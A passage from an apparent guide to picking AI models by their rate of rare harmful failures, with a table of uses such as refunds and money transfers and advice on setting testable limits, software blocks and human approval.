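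| Use | Limit on the tail | What to compare next | Is variety useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a person to choose from | Harmful content | Quality of the chosen idea | Yes |
| Code that a programmer tests and reviews | Destructive commands, leaked passwords | Average cost, including review time | Yes, while looking for a solution |
| Refunds without human review | Unauthorised changes, large wrong payments | Average cost per case | No, like cases need like treatment |
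| Transfers of money | Any wrong transfer above a set amount | Average cost per transfer | No |

The order matters because a high average can't make up for breaking a limit. If a company allows at most one zero per 1,000 outputs, B is ruled out despite its 0.19-point higher average. If the company can tolerate zeros in 2% of outputs, both models pass, and B is the better choice when users take the first answer, provided the extra penalty for a zero is below 19 points. When users pick the best of four, A is the better choice.

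The company should set the limit on the failure rate before it sees the results, and choose a limit it can test. Testing a limit of one failure in a million would take about three million outputs. When failures must be this rare, removing the agent's ability to take the dangerous action, or having software block it, is more practical than relying on a test of the model.

If no model passes, the company can give the agent a smaller job. An agent that makes too many wrong transfers might still prepare transfers for a person to approve, as long as the company checks that the person catches the errors.
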